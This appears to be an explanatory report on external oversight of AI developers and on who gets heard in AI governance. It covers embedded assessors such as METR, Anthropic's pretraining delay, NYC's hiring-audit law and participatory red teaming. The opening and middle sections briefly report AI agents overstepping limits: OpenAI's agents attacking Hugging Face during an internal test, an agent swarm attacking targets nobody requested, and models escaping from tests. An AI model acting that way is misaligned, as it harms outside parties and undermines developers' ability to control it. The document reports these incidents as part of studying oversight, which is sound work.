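Someone testing a released chatbot could not have found out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the agents were part of an internal test. METR could investigate because OpenAI gave it access. External assessors like METR, which are expert bodies with agreed access to a developer's models or staff, are the main alternative to public scrutiny.

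In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. In October, Anthropic named six METR staff for the role (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed with people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, organizations that test AI models or study how they work internally (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

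| | Members of the public | METR staff at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Released models and published documents | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| **Right to publish** | Yes, though terms of service may restrict the testing itself | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, independently |
| **Company's control over reports** | None | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

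Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish, so the middle column describes its most generous arrangement.

The assessors give up some freedom in return for seeing much more. How much they give up depends on what the companies redact. Removing a password from a report does no harm, but removing the name of a training method could leave readers unable to judge whether a problem has gone away. Readers can't see what is missing, so they have to trust the assessor to object if a company cuts too much. Delays also matter, because a warning about an unreleased model is much less useful if it comes out after the release.

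Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners represent a government that can punish the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. Amodei wants a law requiring embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, which would make the comparison more accurate. METR also works at both companies, which helps it compare them, but if it tends to overlook a certain kind of problem, it may do so at both.

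Even with this access, assessors can't replace the local knowledge of testers like those in Singapore.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced several steps that Amodei called voluntary and unilateral. The best known was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights better against theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

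Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. It paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Citing a Reuters report, Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

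Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. A small figure is plausible because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay and its competitors haven't agreed to wait.

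The two claims are compatible, because six weeks may be a large sacrifice for Anthropic and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives. The forecast also measures only timing. If 100 people spend six weeks on alignment instead of frontier work, that adds about eleven and a half years of one person's labour, and the resulting model might be safer, by an unknown amount, even if it isn't much later. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that assumption is wrong, a few weeks of extra care won't be enough.

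### Did the pressure cause any of this?

Amodei's first essay appeared about a week after Coxon's post, but it gives two reasons for slowing down, and public opinion is not one of them. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The second is that, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. METR had published a detailed investigation of that incident in late August. By Amodei's account, Anthropic was influenced by an event that experts had examined from the inside.

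Chief executives seldom admit to giving in to pressure, so his account needs other support, and Anthropic's earlier actions provide some. In June it called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, and Amodei was already asking for mandatory testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations in the summer, before Coxon resigned. Giving outsiders employee-like access also probably takes more than a week to plan.

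All six signatories of the accord faced the same American public, but the two that brought in embedded assessors, Anthropic and OpenAI, had also had models escape from tests. The escapes therefore explain the difference between companies better than general alarm does. However, Coxon had criticized the same two companies, so the comparison can't show whether the escapes or the criticism led them to bring in assessors.

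The training delay is harder still to attribute. Pretraining was due to begin in November, so Anthropic may have decided to postpone it before the MisAnthropic Statement came out. It announced the delay only after its share sale, when bad publicity could no longer reduce the amount it raised. The company's staff may have had more influence than outsiders, since Hubinger and others shared many of Coxon's fears and could leave as he had.

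Public attention could still have had an indirect effect. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. If so, a worried public gives companies more to gain from caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't object to it, though share prices can move for many reasons in a single morning.

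Attention may also make promises harder to drop. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported that Anthropic had removed a core safety commitment earlier in 2026. It is reasonable to expect that quietly ending METR's access would be harder now that so many people are watching, but this will remain untested until a company wants to back out.

The evidence suggests that the summer's incidents and the developers' own concerns probably started most of these changes, while public alarm gave the companies and the White House more reason to act quickly and visibly.

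### Pressure through the ballot box

Voters can influence developers more directly by changing who writes the law. In 2025 technology executives and investors began putting more than $100 million into a pro-AI campaign group, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The AI news site Transformer found in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well.

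Transformer didn't conclude that AI had decided the election, and the issue didn't seem to determine how people voted outside some local races and ballot measures. A campaign group's record also depends on which candidates it chose to back, and in a landslide many candidates win for reasons unrelated to the group's cause.

The election result can still affect developers, because the winners will write the bills regardless of why they won. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Amodei published his proposals for a law four weeks after the vote. The election may explain that timing, but not his support for a law, since Anthropic had favoured regulation for years. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and Trump, who spent September resisting calls for a slowdown, would still have to sign any bill it passes.

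## Who takes part and who is left out

The voters, petitioners and bereaved parents who put pressure on AI companies knew which systems worried them, but many other people don't know that a system has affected them. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that software ranked the applications before anyone read them.

### Applicants who don't know that software scored them

New York City tried to solve this problem with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must get an independent audit every year, post a summary online, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

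The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's impact ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. The law relies on applicants to read the results and avoid employers with unfair tools, so it can only work if applicants find the results.

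In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They had an hour of training and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. This may be an undercount, because some employers send the notice only after someone applies, and the students didn't submit applications. More audits have appeared since, and at least 116 were public by November 2024.

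The low numbers don't prove that most employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies entirely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers can buy the same software, and only one may have to tell applicants about it. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it didn't. An applicant who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. The researchers call this null compliance.

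The audits employers do post may also make the tools on the market look fairer than they are. All but nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study were above 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. A bad result could help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer may prefer to risk the city's fine.

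### Two complaints in two years

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, covered the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) also reports "very few" complaints but gives no number.

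People can complain about a missing audit, summary or notice, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. But someone who never got a notice has little reason to suspect that the employer owed them one.

The system also failed people who knew what to complain about. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

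Suppose employers score 100,000 applicants without giving the required notice. If one applicant in 100 suspects this, and one in 100 of those calls the helpline, the city gets ten calls and the department hears about two or three of them. We therefore can't tell from two complaints in two years whether almost all employers are obeying the law or almost none are.

The department had also checked the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these involved issues such as the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has established that all 17 were actual violations, but the large difference suggests that the city's check was not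 thorough.

The city took the 32 names from publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified companies with published audits. Neither the city nor the comptroller could therefore use the list to catch an employer that had posted nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including clearer instructions for filing complaints. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up ways of finding violations that nobody had complained about. These recommendations were the most likely to help applicants who don't know that a tool scored them, since those applicants wouldn't know they had a reason to complain.

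The city may now enforce the law more actively. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money and staff, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

Other states are requiring notice too. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell employees when they use AI for certain employment decisions, though in June the state postponed its detailed rules on how to do so. From October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to name the tool, explain its purpose and describe the personal data it analyses. Lawmakers dropped a requirement in earlier versions of the Connecticut bill to give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, so rejected applicants may learn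 which tool the employer used without learning what counted against them.

### Access, skill, time and language

Someone who knows about a hiring tool still can't easily examine it. Applicants see only their own results, so they can't compare rejection rates across groups to detect discrimination. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question 20 times, but a job seeker who sends an employer 20 invented applications could lose a real chance of work. Students in the Cornell study weren't asked to submit any. Employers and the auditors they hire often lack access too, because most employers lease their tools from vendors that control the models and their training data.

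The published figures may also leave out an applicant's own group. City rules let auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because ratios based on so few people are unreliable. A fifth of the ratios in the Cornell study were missing for this reason, and most of those were for Indigenous groups. The law also doesn't require figures on age or disability. An audit under Local Law 144 could therefore report no bias in a system that automatically rejects older applicants, like the one in federal regulators' first algorithmic hiring bias case, settled in 2023.

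Reading an audit takes skill, too. None of the reports in the Cornell study explained its results well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Even the trained students had trouble recognizing audits, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were. Someone applying for dozens of jobs after work is unlikely to do better. Testing the most capable models takes even more skill, which is one reason Gray Swan's pool of able testers has been shrinking.

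Language requirements exclude people even from efforts designed to be open. OpenAI's survey on model behaviour was limited to people who could read English, and DEF CON's 2024 contest eventually required entries in English. If safeguards are weaker in many other languages, as Singapore's first challenge suggested, requiring English leaves out many of the people who could report the most faults.

### Whom developers ask

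Developers could overcome some of these barriers by seeking out the people their systems affect, but they seldom do. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Most survey questions were about one specific system, so that respondents would describe what they had done rather than what they thought was good practice.

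| Group | Said the system affected this group | Said they involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |

At most about one in seven of the teams whose systems affected the public involved the public, while 58% involved typical users. This fits the reasons people gave for consulting anyone. The most common was to understand people's needs, and only 11% wanted to give affected people some control over the system.

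The survey didn't use a random sample. Most respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest came through the researchers' online networks, so the exact percentages could differ elsewhere in the industry. Kallina and colleagues also found no significant sign that teams were more likely to involve a group when their system affected it. This result is weak for the general public, because 4% of 130 is about five people. But the gap between 28% and 4% is large enough that the main finding doesn't depend on this test.

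Teams also tended to consult people late. The most common methods were prototype testing and usability testing, which come after a company has decided what to build. None of the ten interviewees said that users or other affected people had helped set the system's purpose. One had warned managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group but found the managers interested only in possible damage to the company's reputation.

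Academic projects have a similar problem. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) combined a review of published research with 12 interviews. According to Kallina and colleagues' summary, the review covered 80 articles, and most of the projects consulted people without letting them influence the main objectives. People who object to a system's purpose may therefore be invited too late to change it.

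Kallina and colleagues reviewed official guidance from 29 organizations, including governments and United Nations bodies, and 26 of them recommended involving outsiders to share decision-making power more evenly. But guidance doesn't give anyone a right to be heard. Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue and no formal way to challenge an employer's claim that the law doesn't apply. The record of Allegheny County's consultation does not include the families the county scores. Civil society organizations were a small minority of the participants in drafting the EU code, and they had no right to take part.

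### A different crowd can reach a different verdict

Leaving people out matters most when groups disagree about what is harmful. Suppose 100 people judge whether a chatbot's joke is unsafe. Ninety belong to a group in which 20% object to it, and ten belong to the group that the joke is about, in which 90% object. Overall, 27% object, so the majority judges the joke safe. If the crowd had 50 people from each group and the same share of each group objected, 55% would object overall and the majority would judge the joke unsafe.

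Developers often collect too few ratings of each answer to reveal such a split. In 2023, researchers at Google and elsewhere released DICES, a dataset designed to show disagreement. For one part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. For another, dozens of people from the United States and India rated each of 990 conversations. The dataset includes each rater's age group, gender and ethnicity, so researchers can compare groups instead of treating every minority opinion as a mistake.

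A crowd that matches the national population will usually contain too few members of a small group to measure what they think. If ten people from a group rate an answer and half call it unsafe, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way. With 100 people it is about 10 points. Researchers therefore have to recruit more people from small groups and report their answers separately. Even then, a developer has to decide what to do when the groups disagree.

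People with different experience may also look for different faults. For *Red teaming with faith leaders*, Lutz and Weyl (2026) asked 11 Christian, Jewish and Muslim leaders to test ChatGPT-5. Developers had already brought in mental health professionals to look for psychological harm, but Lutz and Weyl point out that most people worldwide turn to other kinds of community support in a crisis. The faith leaders identified harms to whole communities as well as to individuals, which suggested different remedies. Eleven people from three related religions can't represent believers in general. To measure what the faith leaders added, researchers could have psychologists test the same model and compare the findings.

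The public may disagree with auditors about where to look for bias. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits concentrate on consequential decisions, such as hiring and child protection, and often judge bias by the size of the gap between groups. The study instead sampled everyday activities and examined whether the type of activity and the size of the gap account for which cases people consider most important. An auditor who assumes they do could miss a small but humiliating bias in an everyday task.

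### Ten thousand written comments

Written consultation seems to avoid many of these problems, since anyone can send a comment. In February 2025 the White House's science office asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. It received just over 10,000 responses from companies, trade associations, universities, campaign groups and individuals.

OpenAI asked the government to protect developers' freedom to train models on copyrighted material, while more than 400 actors, musicians and film-makers urged the government not to weaken copyright for AI companies. OpenAI also wanted a federal policy so that developers wouldn't have to follow differing state laws.

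The plan came out in July. It supported faster permits for data centres and encouraged open-weight models. It also said that federal AI funding shouldn't go to states with burdensome AI rules. This was close to what OpenAI wanted, but it didn't override state laws. The plan left the copyright dispute unresolved.

This is weak evidence that OpenAI's comment changed the plan. President Trump had ordered officials in January to remove barriers to American AI development, so the administration and the industry already agreed on much. Artists could equally say that their letter had kept a copyright exemption out of the plan. A US agency generally has to respond to significant comments when it makes a binding rule, but not when it requests information, so most commenters had no way to learn whether their comments had made any difference.

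Companies also get more help with commenting. WilmerHale, in its note on New York's consumer agency, tells businesses which bills and draft rules are open for comment and advises them to act before the text is final. Few job applicants have a law firm to track proposals that affect them. The rules for Local Law 144 went through two rounds of public comment, but the final version let employers decide whether it applied to them.

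### Ways to bring more people in

Payment helps people who can't afford to volunteer, but a bounty rewards only success, so most entrants get nothing. A fee for attending pays everyone for their time. Even then, organizers have to recruit widely. In the Cornell study, course credit attracted 155 student investigators, but they all came from one class and mostly searched employers that hire Cornell graduates. The study therefore provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs, where employers may use different tools.

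Translation lets more people take part in an event, but organizers also need judges who understand the answers, such as the annotators Singapore recruited from each country. A judge reading a literal translation may not be able to tell whether local people would find a phrase insulting.

Random selection, which France used for its climate convention, keeps the loudest volunteers from dominating a panel. But it represents small groups poorly. If 1% of the population belongs to an affected group, a random panel of 150 has about a 22% chance of including none of its members. Organizers can reserve places for the group, as Amsterdam now does for benefit recipients on its advisory council. But organizers first have to know which groups a system affects, and people in those groups may not know they are affected.

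AI tools could make laws easier to understand. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people find, question and revise rules about AI. Its library has 3,653 versions of bills, city policies and national strategies. A user can ask what a bill requires, open the passage that supports the answer and draft an amendment.

The researchers tested AI-Voyager's search component on 360 questions. The 15 passages it retrieved for each question contained an average of 83.0% of the evidence needed, compared with 80.5% for the best alternative. It missed about a sixth of the evidence, and in a law the missing passage might be the exception that changes the answer.

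Gaikwad and colleagues also gave two AI bills to 24 people who knew little about them. When asked what they would change, participants mostly raised questions about how the bills would work, such as what they covered and who would enforce them. Such questions are useful. For example, an applicant reading Local Law 144 could have asked who decides whether an employer's tool is covered. But participants rarely opened the cited passages to check the answers, so they might not have noticed an error. The study didn't test the tools for drafting and publishing amendments, and it can't show whether lawmakers would respond to them.

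AI-Voyager can also present a bill from the viewpoint of a civilian, a policymaker or a developer. Gaikwad and colleagues say that these viewpoints don't represent real communities. This matters because an official could otherwise treat a simulated resident as an easy substitute for asking a real one. Easier drafting could also lead to machine-written submissions taking up the time that staff need for real ones, as already happens in bug bounty programmes.

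### The burden on those who take part

More consultations can also overburden people. Local Law 144 relies on applicants to find an audit, understand it and decide whether to apply. Privacy laws take a similar approach, and *Null Compliance* cites an estimate that reading companies' privacy disclosures would take each person hundreds of hours a year. Applicants who object to a hiring tool can ask for another method, but employers don't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. Other applicants may have no sure way to avoid the tool except giving up the job.

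Testing can also be distressing, because people looking for harmful answers have to read them. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues organized a workshop on how to expand red teaming while protecting testers' well-being (*Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, 2026). Automated tests could spare people some repetitive work, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm. If developers keep turning to the same small communities for that judgement, those communities will do much of the unpleasant work. Lutz and Weyl want to train faith leaders and other community leaders for safety work, which would add to the duties of people others already rely on in a crisis.

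Some remedies would take no time from affected people. New York has no central register of hiring audits, so applicants have to search each employer's website. If employers had to file every audit in one place, a few specialists could check them on behalf of everyone. The law could also require employers to declare whether they use any scoring tool, including those they believe it doesn't cover. Researchers could then question an employer's reasons for claiming an exemption without waiting for a rejected applicant to guess that software was involved.
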